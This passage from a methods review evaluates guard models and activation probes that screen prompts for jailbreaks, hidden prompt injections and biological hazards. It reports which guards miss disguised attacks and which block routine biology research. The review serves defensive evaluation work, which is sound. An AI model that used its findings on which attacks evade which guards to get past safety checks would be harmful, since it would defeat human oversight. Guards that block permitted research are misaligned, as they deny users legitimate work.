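2. Remove duplicates across sets. Leaving out a set does not remove copies of its prompts from the others. If two sets share a source, leave them out together.
3. Reserve part of the training data for validation, and use only that part to choose the threshold and any other settings. For example, the developer might take the lowest threshold that flags no more than 1% of legitimate validation prompts.
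4. Train the guard, fix everything, and run it once on the held-out set.
5. Report recall and the false-positive rate for each set, with the number of prompts and a 95% interval.
6. For a leave-one-dataset-out test, repeat steps 3 to 5 with the next set.

Fixing the threshold before the test matters because the best threshold varies between datasets. In Fomin's study, the threshold with the highest F1 ranged from 0.01 on one dataset to 0.73 on another. A developer who chose the threshold after seeing the test results would report better performance than the model would be likely to achieve on new requests.

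The same applies to every other setting. Fomin's probe caught 43% of HarmBench when it read the activations at the end of the user's message and 65% when it read them just before the model's answer. For LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, the figures were 71% and 29%. To compare models, Fomin chose the layer by its leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, which probably makes the results of that comparison slightly too good.

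For the interval, the Wilson formula works well even with small samples and extreme rates. If the guard flags k of n prompts, p = k/n and z = 1.96, the limits are:

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

If the guard raises no false alarms on n legitimate prompts, a quick upper limit on its false-positive rate is 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes at least 300 legitimate prompts, about twice as many as BioTIER has. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. If they come in families, such as RefusalBench's triples, the developer can repeatedly resample whole families with replacement and see how much the result varies.

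### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. A developer has trained a guard model on set A and tests it on held-out prompts from A and on two sets not used in training.

| Set (invented) | Harmful prompts flagged | Recall (95% interval) | Legitimate prompts flagged | False-positive rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 291 of 300 | 97% (94–98%) | 3 of 300 | 1% (0.3–3%) |
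| B | 71 of 100 | 71% (61–79%) | 6 of 100 | 6% (3–12%) |
| C | 19 of 50 | 38% (26–52%) | 11 of 50 | 22% (13–35%) |
| All prompts pooled | 381 of 450 | 85% | 20 of 450 | 4% |

The pooled figures don't match the guard's results on any of the three sets, even though they look acceptable. They depend mostly on how many prompts came from A. If the developer tested three times as many prompts from A and the guard's rates on each set stayed the same, pooled recall would rise to 92% and the pooled false-positive rate would fall to 2.5%.

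Averaging the rates for the three sets with equal weight gives 69% and 10%. This removes the effect of set size but still hides the failure on C, where the guard misses most harmful requests and blocks more than one in five legitimate ones. If a laboratory's requests resemble those in C, the rates on C are the relevant ones for that laboratory.

The separate rates also show that the guard ranks prompts worse on C than on A, because recall fell while the false-positive rate rose. If all the scores had simply moved up or down, both rates would have moved in the same direction, and a new threshold might have been enough. The rates imply an AUC of at least 0.96 on A (0.97 × 0.99) and at most 0.86 on C (1 − 0.22 × 0.62). The developer should look for missing topics, shortcuts or a different labelling rule.

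### Fomin's study of 18 datasets

Fomin's study, published in February 2026, is the most detailed test of this kind, and the first section gave its main result. Of its 105,000 prompts, 47% are malicious. These include jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails or tool results, and attempts to extract a password. The harmless prompts include office emails. Fomin trained simple linear probes on four language models and ran both kinds of test on each.

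| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

The rounded AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of the published figures is probably slightly wrong. A developer looking at the cross-validation results would have had no reason to prefer one model over another, although the gap was twice as large for the Qwen models. A partial run with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B gave 0.910, almost the same as the 8-billion-parameter version.

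Results for single datasets vary far more. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's accuracy on SafeGuard, a mix of attacks and harmless prompts, fell from 97.9% on the official test portion to 96.7% when Fomin left the set out of training. On Jayavibhav, another mixed set, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. On the office emails, which are all harmless, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both contain direct harmful requests. Results also depended on the language model. The probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool results, on Llama-3.1-8B and none of it on Qwen-3.5-2B.

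The 8.4-point gap probably understates the problem, because several harmless datasets were easy under both tests and shrink the pooled gap. On five datasets with both labels, the accuracy gap averaged 12.5 points. Fomin excluded a sixth, in which 95% of the prompts are malicious. Including it would have raised the gap to 41.1 points.

More complex probes did not solve the problem. On Llama-3.1-8B, a plain linear probe reached an AUC of 0.912, higher than a small neural network (0.841) or a linear probe on sparse-autoencoder features (0.838). But on Gemma, the sparse-autoencoder probe was more accurate than the plain linear probe (76.2% against 68.3%).

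Fomin also compared the Llama probe with existing guards at equal false-positive rates. At 3.0%, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests and the probe caught 63.9%. For attacks hidden in emails and other documents, Llama Guard caught 27.4% and the probe caught 60.4%. Which guard is better therefore depends on the kind of attack, and a score pooled over all attacks would depend on how many of each the test contained. The comparison is also not quite even, because Fomin could leave datasets out of the probe's training but not out of Llama Guard's.

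A language model used as a judge was even less predictable. Its recall on hidden attacks ranged from 11% to 93% across four versions of its instructions. The version with 93% recall also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

### What causes the gap

One likely explanation is that the probes learn to recognise datasets. Even from the raw activations, a classifier could identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. This shows that the information is available to a probe, but not that the probe uses it.

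The retention measure, r_j, tests this more directly. It is the smallest share of a feature's weight that remains when Fomin leaves out any one dataset. One feature that was much more active on attacks kept only 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if r_j is below 0.5, and 14 of the 50 most important features on Llama and 22 of 50 on Gemma meet that criterion.

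These counts depend on the cut-off. On Llama, the share counted as shortcuts is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. A low r_j does not prove that a feature is a shortcut, because a feature can also lose weight when a similar feature takes over that weight. Because r_j is a minimum, if everything else stays the same, adding datasets can lower r_j but not raise it.

Fomin then removed the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe. If these features caused the gap, removing them should have improved performance on unseen datasets. Instead, the mean AUC on the datasets with both labels went from 0.867 to 0.866, probably because the remaining features contain much of the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The cause could be shortcuts spread over hundreds of features, or something else, such as kinds of attack that the training data lacked.

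Fomin also tried seven standard repairs, six on Llama and the last on Gemma.

| Repair | Change on left-out datasets, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier for using information that identifies the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
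| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the version |
| Set the 22 shortcut features on Gemma to zero | +0.7 |

None of the repairs came close to closing the gap. Most of these changes appear to be in accuracy, so they are not strictly comparable with the 8.4 points of AUC, but they are small. Balancing the labels was unlikely to help because the original probe already balanced them. Fomin did not search all possible settings, and the results of the first repair varied from run to run, so a better-tuned version might do more.

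The second repair, which removed the 16 directions that identify the dataset, made the probe worse overall. It raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so removing one damages the other.

Even without a repair, retention can make a probe's decisions easier to interpret. Multiplying each feature's contribution to a score by r_j gives less weight to features that depend on one dataset. This changed the list of the 20 most influential features for 981 of 1,000 prompts. Nobody has yet tested whether people find the new lists more useful.

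### A repetition with 29 datasets

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the test with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. They left out each dataset in turn for five types of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, though their paper is mainly about how typing errors affect probes. They work at the same company, Zenity, and their collection includes all 18 of the earlier datasets, so their work extends the earlier test rather than independently replicating it.

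The linear probe's AUC fell from 0.998 in cross-validation to a mean of 0.814 on left-out datasets. The best mean AUC on left-out datasets was 0.918, from a different type of probe. AUC can be calculated separately for only the seven datasets that contain both labels. The accuracy column below covers all 29 datasets, at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Probe | Mean AUC of seven datasets | AUC of the same seven pooled | Accuracy, all datasets |
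|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, reads the end of the message | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Linear, averages the last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| Small neural network, averages all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Attention, weights the most relevant tokens | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| MultiMax, uses the highest-scoring tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

A different probe is best in each column. The mean and pooled AUCs differ because pooling compares harmful prompts from one dataset with harmless prompts from another. Each left-out dataset has its own trained probe, and a score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. A probe can therefore rank prompts well within every dataset and still have a poor pooled AUC. Fomin's 0.912 is also a pooled figure, which is another reason to look at the results for each dataset.

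The choice of probe changed average accuracy across all the datasets by less than 5 points. Accuracy varied much more between datasets, with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, so David and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on which dataset they leave out. But the averages don't show how much the type of probe mattered on some datasets. The linear probe caught all of InjecAgent, while the MultiMax probe caught 6.6%. On xLAM, a set of harmless requests for software tools, MultiMax correctly passed 99.9% and the linear probe passed 7.3%.

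All five types of probe wrongly flagged at least 97% of APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations in which an assistant uses tools over several turns.

The drop is even clearer at a strict threshold. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the linear probe's recall was 97.4% in cross-validation but averaged 38.9% when each of the seven datasets was left out of training, ranging from 0.5% to 93.5%. Recall fell this far even though the researchers reset the threshold for each dataset using its own labels, an advantage no developer would have in practice. The lowest figure is unreliable, though, because about 99% of that dataset's 5,000 prompts are malicious, leaving only about 50 harmless ones to set the threshold.

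At least one pair of datasets may also be too closely related for a fair test. The paper lists the same online repository as the source of two collections of Python exercises. If that is correct, holding out one collection left very similar prompts in the training data, which would help explain why every probe classified at least 99% of each collection correctly.

### What may carry over to biology

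Both collections cover general harmful requests and attacks on AI systems, and neither paper reports separate results for biology. The lesson should still apply to biology, because biological prompt sets also come from a few teams with their own templates, topics and labelling rules, and a random split leaves all of these the same in the training and test data.

The size of the gap may be quite different for a biosecurity guard. It could be smaller because the guard has a narrower task. Fomin's datasets range from password extraction to attacks hidden in emails, so leaving one out can remove an entire kind of attack. The gap could also be larger, because benchmark makers disagree about which biology requests are harmful. Unless the developer relabelled the prompts first, some of that disagreement would look like failure by the guard.

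Biology also has much less data. Fomin's probes always had at least 90,000 training prompts. A developer who combined BioTIER, RefusalBench and BioSecBench-Refusal to test on SPIKE-Bench would have 790. A guard trained on so few examples might do badly on SPIKE-Bench because it had seen almost no requests like the ones in that benchmark. More data could fix that even if the standard repairs could not.

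An average over so few sets would also be very uncertain. If accuracy varied between biological sets as much as it did between the 29 general ones, the standard error would be 13 to 15 points for four sets, compared with about 5 points for 29. Testing more prompts from the same four sets would barely reduce this error. New sets from other teams, even small ones, would reduce it more.

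## What tests on unseen prompts show about existing guard models

Unlike its developers, someone who downloads a finished guard model can't keep prompts out of its training data, and usually has no full list of what that data contains. They can instead test the guard on prompts its developers are unlikely to have seen. One recent study did this for biology, and two others did it for harmful requests and attacks in general. All three report severe failures. The guards could have failed because they had memorised benchmarks, because the new prompts were harder, or because they weren't built for the task.

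### LatchBio's test of six open guards

On 4 August 2026, the French AI company Mistral announced an open guard model in *Introducing Shieldstral*. Within days, LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested Shieldstral and five other open guard models on biology. LatchBio's earlier study of whole AI systems could distinguish the main model's refusals from blocks by a company's filters, but could not show which kind of filter had blocked a request. Testing the classifiers alone avoids that problem.

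LatchBio took the tasks from BioSecBench-Refusal. It used 40 of the 61 routine tasks, which come from published research, and 33 of the 46 red-team tasks, which hide a hazard in attached data. Because an input classifier cannot open files, LatchBio pasted the contents of each data file, such as a DNA sequence or a table, into the request. Each guard classified every task three times, and the majority classification counted. Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard take a written policy as part of their input, so LatchBio gave both a policy on biological weapons and dual-use pathogens. The other four guards used their built-in harm categories.

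| Guard | Red-team tasks flagged (of 33) | Routine tasks flagged (of 40) | Correct (of 73) | Recall minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 25 (76%) | 22 (55%) | 43 (59%) | 0.21 |
| WildGuard (Allen AI) | 11 (33%) | 11 (28%) | 40 (55%) | 0.06 |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | 3 (9%) | 5 (13%) | 38 (52%) | −0.03 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 8 (24%) | 11 (28%) | 37 (51%) | −0.03 |
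| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Not given | 14 (35%) | Not given | Not given |
| Shieldstral (Mistral), best threshold | 0 | 0 | 40 (55%) | 0 |
| No guard at all | 0 | 0 | 40 (55%) | 0 |

Some of these counts follow from percentages. WildGuard's recall is an inference from LatchBio's remark that its overall score tied with Shieldstral's best.

### How much the scores show

LatchBio gives Llama Guard 4 an overall score of 58% and concludes that most of the guards fail to beat a coin flip. A better comparison is a system that flags nothing, which would offer no protection but still get 55% right because 40 of the 73 tasks are routine. Llama Guard 4 got only three more tasks right than that system. Youden's J, or recall minus the false-positive rate, is a fairer measure because it gives that system a score of 0.

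By that measure, only Llama Guard 4 is clearly above the rest, and even its score of 0.21 could be due to chance. A guard that flagged tasks at random, at the same overall rate, would show a gap this large in one direction or the other about 7% of the time. Its recall of 76% on the 33 red-team tasks has a 95% interval of about 59–87%, and its false-positive rate of 55% has one of about 40–69%. The test shows that Llama Guard 4 flags far more tasks than the other guards, but not that it can tell the two kinds of task apart.

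LatchBio's published score for Nemotron is probably a mistake. It puts Nemotron last with roughly 28% correct, but LatchBio also reports that the model caught 9% of the threats and accepted 88% of the routine work. Those rates imply 38 correct answers out of 73, or 52%. A score of 28% would be far worse than chance, whereas 52% fits a guard that hardly flags anything.

Shieldstral returns a score between 0 and 1, so LatchBio could also calculate an AUC, which was 0.41. The 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.54. This includes 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing, so the result doesn't establish LatchBio's conclusion that the guard ranks the tasks backwards.

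LatchBio also points out that the routine tasks had a mean score of 0.072, about fourteen times the threats' mean of 0.005. A few tasks could account for the entire difference. If three routine tasks scored 0.9, the other 37 would average about 0.005, the same as the threats.

Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, uses a default threshold of 0.5. With this policy and that threshold, Shieldstral would have missed all 33 threats. Their mean score implies a total of only about 0.17, so none of them can have reached 0.5. At most five of the routine tasks can have reached it. Since Shieldstral would have caught none of the 33 threats, its true recall on tasks like these is unlikely to be above about 10%.

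Lowering the threshold did not help. At the lowest threshold that LatchBio reports, Shieldstral caught 24% of the threats and blocked more than half the routine work. (The company also gives 0% as its score at the worst threshold. That can't be right, because getting every task wrong would require every routine task to score above every threat, and the AUC would then be 0.)

### The reasons the guards gave

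Three of the guards label each prompt they block with a category of harm, and many of these labels made no sense. Qwen3Guard labelled a prompt about a gene drive against malaria mosquitoes "Sexual Content" and one about a study of how flu strains are related "Jailbreak". Llama Guard 4 labelled a prompt about an Ebola diagnostic test "Code Interpreter Abuse".

Llama Guard 4 has a category for weapons of mass destruction, and its definition mentions biological weapons. The guard used it 34 times on routine research and 3 times on threats. These figures must count individual runs, since the guard flagged only 22 routine tasks. On that reading, the guard applied the category to 28% of the 120 routine runs and 3% of the 99 red-team runs, so the category was worse than chance at telling biological threats from routine research in this test.

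Llama Guard 4 flagged most of the threats it caught as code abuse. LatchBio suspects that the guard was reacting to the presence of a script or sequence file in the request. If so, the 76% recall depends on the data being pasted into the request, and it might not hold in a system that sends the guard only the typed text. Pasting harmless sequences into the same requests would show whether the flags depend on the content of the data or just its presence.

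A decision to block can be correct even when the category is wrong. If a guard model's list has no category for biology, a biological threat must be labeled as something else. But an operator who uses the categories to decide which flags a biologist should review would send most of these flags to the wrong person.

Gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before it answers. This reasoning mentioned dual-use in 68–81% of runs and cited the policy in 72–82%, so the model was at least applying the right concept. On the red-team tasks, it still concluded that the request was legitimate in 84% of runs. In one case, it accepted that a DNA construct was for crop improvement without analysing the sequence, which contained the hazard.

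LatchBio compared the length of this reasoning in right and wrong answers. On threats, the median was 343 words when the guard was right and 141 when it was wrong. On routine tasks, the reverse was true, with a median of 202 words when it was right and 321 when it was wrong. The company suggests that more reasoning helps the guard find hidden threats but can also lead it to block legitimate work. A simpler description of these results is that the guard writes more when it flags a task. Making it reason for longer might therefore raise both recall and false alarms.

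The policy may also cause some of the guard's false alarms. The guard identified the purpose of the gene-drive task as defensive but flagged the request because a specific engineering design would give meaningful uplift. Under LatchBio's policy, defensive work is safe only if it provides no such uplift, and the policy covers help with dual-use pathogens as well as weapons. According to the benchmark, its routine tasks include work that a strict developer might refuse. If biologists relabelled the 40 tasks under the policy that the guard received, some of the 11 false alarms might be correct.

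### Whether the guards react to disease names

The routine tasks that guards blocked most often were a toolkit for engineering Salmonella, the malaria gene drive, a clone for a mouse model of multiple sclerosis, and a study of how a meningitis virus binds. Five of the six guards blocked each of these, and four blocked the Ebola test. LatchBio thinks the guards react to the names, which would have appeared alongside outbreaks and infection in their training text.

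This is plausible, and it would be the same shortcut that earlier sections described, but the evidence is a list of the worst cases. Wintermute and colleagues describe the routine tasks as generally rich in words that could set off a safeguard, so the guards probably passed many other tasks that contain them. Comparing how often guards block tasks with and without such a name would test the idea. The multiple sclerosis task also fits poorly because the disease is not infectious. The Salmonella task received Shieldstral's highest score of all 73, but Llama Guard 4 passed it, so the name is not enough to trigger every guard.

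A test that changes only the pathogen's name and keeps the risk equally low would answer the question better. For example, it could pair a request for a diagnostic test for Ebola with the same request for a common cold virus. Weidener and colleagues built matched triples that come close, but the name and the actual risk change together in them.

SecureBio interprets over-refusal by main models differently, as wrong judgments about questions close to the boundary of dangerous knowledge. The two explanations are hard to separate because questions close to that boundary are also more likely to name a dangerous organism.

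### Whether the test was fair

LatchBio acknowledges that some of the guards were not trained on tasks like these, and that only Llama Guard 4's categories explicitly mention biological weapons. It argues that guards should cover the tasks anyway, because many AI companies treat biological weapons as a core threat.

That is a good reason to include biology in a guard's categories, but a weaker reason to judge guards on these red-team tasks, which were designed to get past a check of the wording. To catch one, a guard would have to work out what a piece of DNA does from raw sequence data, without any analysis software, which a human biologist would also struggle to do. The results therefore don't measure how well the same guards handle plainly worded harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, the previous version of Meta's guard, flagged about 84% of the plainly worded toxin-design requests in SPIKE-Bench.

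The false alarms are harder to excuse because a guard model doesn't need sequence analysis to allow a request for an Ebola test. If a developer installed Llama Guard 4 in a tool for biologists, it would block ordinary work.

Shieldstral's training and the way LatchBio set it up may explain part of its result. According to the technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), Mistral trained it on about 54.1 million examples, of which 45.2 million came from open text datasets on subjects such as toxicity, hate speech and jailbreaks. Its instructions also set how strict the guard should be, but LatchBio's policy specified no level. Mistral recommends one policy per question, whereas LatchBio's policy covered weapons, dual-use pathogens and the concealment of hazardous constructs together. Mistral also warns that the guard is less reliable on very long documents. A different set-up might have produced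 somewhat higher scores, but it probably couldn't have enabled the guard to tell what a disguised sequence does.

General benchmarks would not have predicted these results. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports average F1 scores on public text benchmarks: 84.9% for both Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, 84.0% for Qwen3Guard, 83.3% for a Nemotron guard and 69.1% for Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4, which scored lowest of these five, flagged the most threats in LatchBio's test.

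Guards commonly perform much better on some subjects than on others. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on eight domains, none of them biology. Llama Guard 4's F1 was 83.5% on cybersecurity and 5.3% on requests that break the EU AI Act. WildGuard's F1 ranged from 55.0% on code to 86.5% on finance. Each domain had its own rules for what counts as harmful, so the low scores reflect both unfamiliar subjects and rules that the guards' makers had not adopted.

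LatchBio also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its staff helped write the benchmark, and its *Latch Biosecurity* advertises benchmarks, audits and red-teaming for AI companies. LatchBio published its policy text and method, but only two of the benchmark's 107 tasks are public, so most outsiders can't check the labels or repeat the test. A run by a team with no stake in the result would be more useful than another by LatchBio.

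The full benchmark is at least not impossible for a whole system. LatchBio later reported that xAI's Grok 4.6 scored higher on it than any system LatchBio had tested before. The score was a weighted sum of threats refused and routine tasks completed. The main model in that benchmark can open and analyse the files, which an input classifier cannot do.

### Young's public and unpublished prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 that Young wrote for the study. Both sets cover attacks and harmful requests in general. The table lists the nine guards for which Young published both scores. Its last column covers all the legitimate prompts in the study, nearly all of them public.

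| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, unpublished prompts | Fall in points | Legitimate prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 94.3% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 89.8% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 64.1% |
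| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 95.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 97.3% |

The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because about 38% of the public prompts are legitimate, compared with 7% of the unpublished ones. A guard that flagged everything would score 62% on the public prompts and 93% on the unpublished ones. But this difference can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy. Young's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and only 29–36% of the 135 harmful unpublished ones, a drop far too large to be chance.

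Young names IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best at generalising, but the data don't support the paper's suggestion that it or LlamaGuard-3-1B may be a better choice where new kinds of attack are likely. The same calculation gives Granite a recall of only about 50% on both groups, so the different mix of prompts could account for its whole fall of 6.5 points. Granite and LlamaGuard-3-1B also passed the fewest legitimate prompts, at about 65%, and a guard that flags more prompts of every kind will do better on a test in which 93% of the prompts are harmful. The small drop isn't typical of all IBM's guards, since the newer Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B fell by 37.9 points.

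Young reports that Granite correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and let 12.5% through. For the remaining 38% or so, Young's software seems to have found no verdict in Granite's answers, and the study counts these as errors. If a real system blocked every request for which the guard gave no verdict, Granite's recall would be about 87% and its false-positive rate 34%. If the system let those requests pass, the figures would be 50% and 26%.

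Guard models that generate text sometimes answer a request as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. Granite did this in 11.1% of its responses and Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6%. Some of those answers contained the harmful material that the guard was supposed to stop. LatchBio saw a related failure in WildGuard, which sometimes responded to long DNA sequences by repeating one phrase or inventing more sequence.

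### Memorised benchmarks or harder prompts

Young offers two main explanations for the drops. Guards may have seen the public prompts in training, in which case the 91.0% partly measures memory, or they may have overfitted to the style of those prompts. Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination.

The unpublished prompts were also harder, because Young wrote them to be difficult and chose kinds of attack that seemed likely to succeed. Even a guard that had never seen a public benchmark would probably have made more errors on them than on the public prompts. Nobody wrote a matching set of new but easy prompts to separate the effect of novelty from the effect of difficulty.

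Young's error rates suggest that difficulty explains much of the fall. The guards' combined error rate was 9–28% on the JailbreakBench categories and 77–97% on Young's five largest or hardest new categories. But it was also high, at 57% and 55%, on two other public collections of jailbreaks. The kind of prompt therefore makes a large difference even among public prompts, though the guards may have trained on some public sets and not others.

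The labels may also explain a small share of the guards' errors. Annotators agreed closely on the unpublished prompts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, but they were applying Young's rule, and the guards' developers had used their own. Ten of the prompts are boundary cases, and the guards made errors on these 89% of the time. Another developer might count some of those errors as correct.

Young also ran five guards with seven different sets of instructions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point, which Young takes as a sign that it understands harm and doesn't just match patterns. Its 33.8% accuracy on the unpublished prompts is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. The requests stayed the same when the instructions changed, and 90% of them were public, so a guard that had memorised the public requests would also have shown little variation.

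### A perfect score and a zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) compares its own detector with several others. One of these, from the security company Protect AI, had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts and 0.000 on another 200. Neves and colleagues call this evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise to attacks published after the detector's release.

The two sets test different things. A language model wrote the 50 prompts, which include prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmless requests. The other set, JBB-Behaviors, is the part of JailbreakBench that lists 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones. The harmful requests are direct and don't try to override any instructions.

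Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector for prompt injection and states that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". JBB-Behaviors contains no injections, so even a perfect injection detector would flag nothing in it and have an F1 of 0 as a detector of harmful requests. This model also had an F1 of 0, with a recall of 0.00 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. That result is expected from the change of task and is not evidence of memorisation.

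The perfect score is not strong evidence of memorisation either, because familiar patterns in 50 fairly obvious prompts could produce it without any copying. Neves and colleagues' concern about overlap with public data is that the language model that wrote the prompts may have reproduced well-known attack patterns. They don't report finding any of the prompts in the detector's training data. They could have searched for copies, since the download page, Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, lists seven public datasets, including one of prompt injections and one of jailbreaks.

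The claim that the requests appeared after the detector is also doubtful, because the JailbreakBench paper and the files on Protect AI's page both seem to date from about April 2024.

The F1 of 0.000 is also inconsistent with the method Neves and colleagues describe, which is to report the highest F1 at any threshold. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, flagging everything gives a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, and so an F1 of 0.667. The highest F1 can't be lower than that, so the 0.000 must come from a fixed threshold or from too narrow a range of thresholds. The detector's AUC was 0.600, slightly better than guessing.

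GuardNet's F1 fell from 0.92 on the 50 prompts to 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors, only a little above the same baseline of flagging everything. It wrongly flagged 53% of the benign requests there. Neves and colleagues had raised the F1 on the 50 prompts from 0.77 to 0.92 by moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65, and they acknowledge that choosing a threshold on the test set inflates the result.

astoreyai's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*, a model card from an independent developer, reports a fairer test of the Protect AI detector, on a second set of prompt injections. On 116 prompts from a public injection dataset, the detector raised no false alarms but caught only 36.7% of the injections, for an F1 of 53.7%. After the developer trained it further on examples from the same dataset, it caught 81.7%. The test is small, and nobody seems to have checked these figures independently. But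 the task is still detecting prompt injections, so the low recall is much better evidence of a problem with new prompts than the zero on JBB-Behaviors.

### How to tell the causes apart

When a guard model scores lower on one prompt set than on another, the scores alone don't show why, because the sets usually differ in several ways. Changing one thing at a time makes the cause easier to identify.

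| Comparison | Likely cause if the guard does much worse on the second |
|---|---|
| Public prompts, then new ones written to the same specification | Memorised prompts |
| New prompts in the style of the public ones, then equally difficult prompts in another style | Dependence on style |
| Easy new prompts, then difficult new ones in a similar style | Difficulty |
| The same prompts labelled by the guard's own definition of harm, then by the test's definition | A change of task or labelling rule |

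The last comparison needs no new prompts, so it takes the least work and should be done first. For the Protect AI detector, reading the model card would have been enough.

Writing new prompts exactly as difficult as the public ones is hard, so it helps to also test a guard finished before the public set was released, which cannot have memorised it. Suppose this older guard catches 80% of the public prompts and 55% of the new ones. Memorisation can't explain this 25-point drop, so it can serve as an estimate of the effect of difficulty. If a later guard drops 57 points on the same prompts, the other 32 points or so could come from memorisation or from fitting the public style too closely. This estimate assumes that difficulty affects both guards equally, which is more believable if several older guards drop by similar amounts.

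Researchers can also test directly whether a model that generates text has memorised benchmark examples. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes such a test on GPT-4.1, which it used to detect prompt injections. The test gave the model the beginning of a benchmark example and compared its continuation with the real ending. The example counted as memorised if the two were more than 0.6 similar, on a scale based on how many edits would turn one into the other.

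This method can miss contamination in guard models. A classifier such as Protect AI's can't continue a text, and a language model trained to answer only "yes" or "no" may no longer do so even if it has memorised the prompt. A guard could also have learned the right label for a prompt without being able to recite it. Finding memorised examples is therefore strong evidence of contamination, but failing to find any is only weak evidence against it.

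Memorised test prompts are probably a smaller problem for biology benchmarks than for general ones currently. Guard makers are unlikely to have trained by accident on restricted-access sets such as SPIKE-Bench and most of BioSecBench-Refusal. WMDP-Bio is an exception because its questions have been public since 2024.

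## How to estimate performance on real requests

A guard that does well on unseen benchmark prompts can still do badly in a real product. Benchmarks contain a few hundred prompts, many of them harmful, while nearly all requests to a chatbot are legitimate. An operator can use its own traffic to measure quite precisely how often the guard flags legitimate requests, but it is far harder to measure how many harmful requests get through.

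### What benchmark prompts leave out

Most biological benchmark prompts stand alone, whereas real requests are often part of longer work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a bird flu researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about planning studies, analysing data and writing up results. A guard that scored each message separately would have very little of that project as context.

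Real requests also come with files and tools, and a guard that receives only the typed message can't check them. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can use a web browser, run code and read documents from a user's Google Drive. OpenAI switched on its biology safeguards for the agent as a precaution.

Over a long conversation, the risk of a false alarm adds up. If a guard wrongly flags a share f of legitimate messages, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation of t messages is:

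1 − (1 − f)^t

If a guard model wrongly flags 0.05% of messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1% in a conversation of 20 messages and 63% in one of 2,000. In practice, false alarms cluster, so they interrupt fewer conversations than this calculation predicts, but interrupt those repeatedly. A published false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per message or per conversation.

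### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its guard has a recall of 90%. The table shows the result at three false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.05% | 90 | About 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.0009% | 90 | About 90 | 50% |

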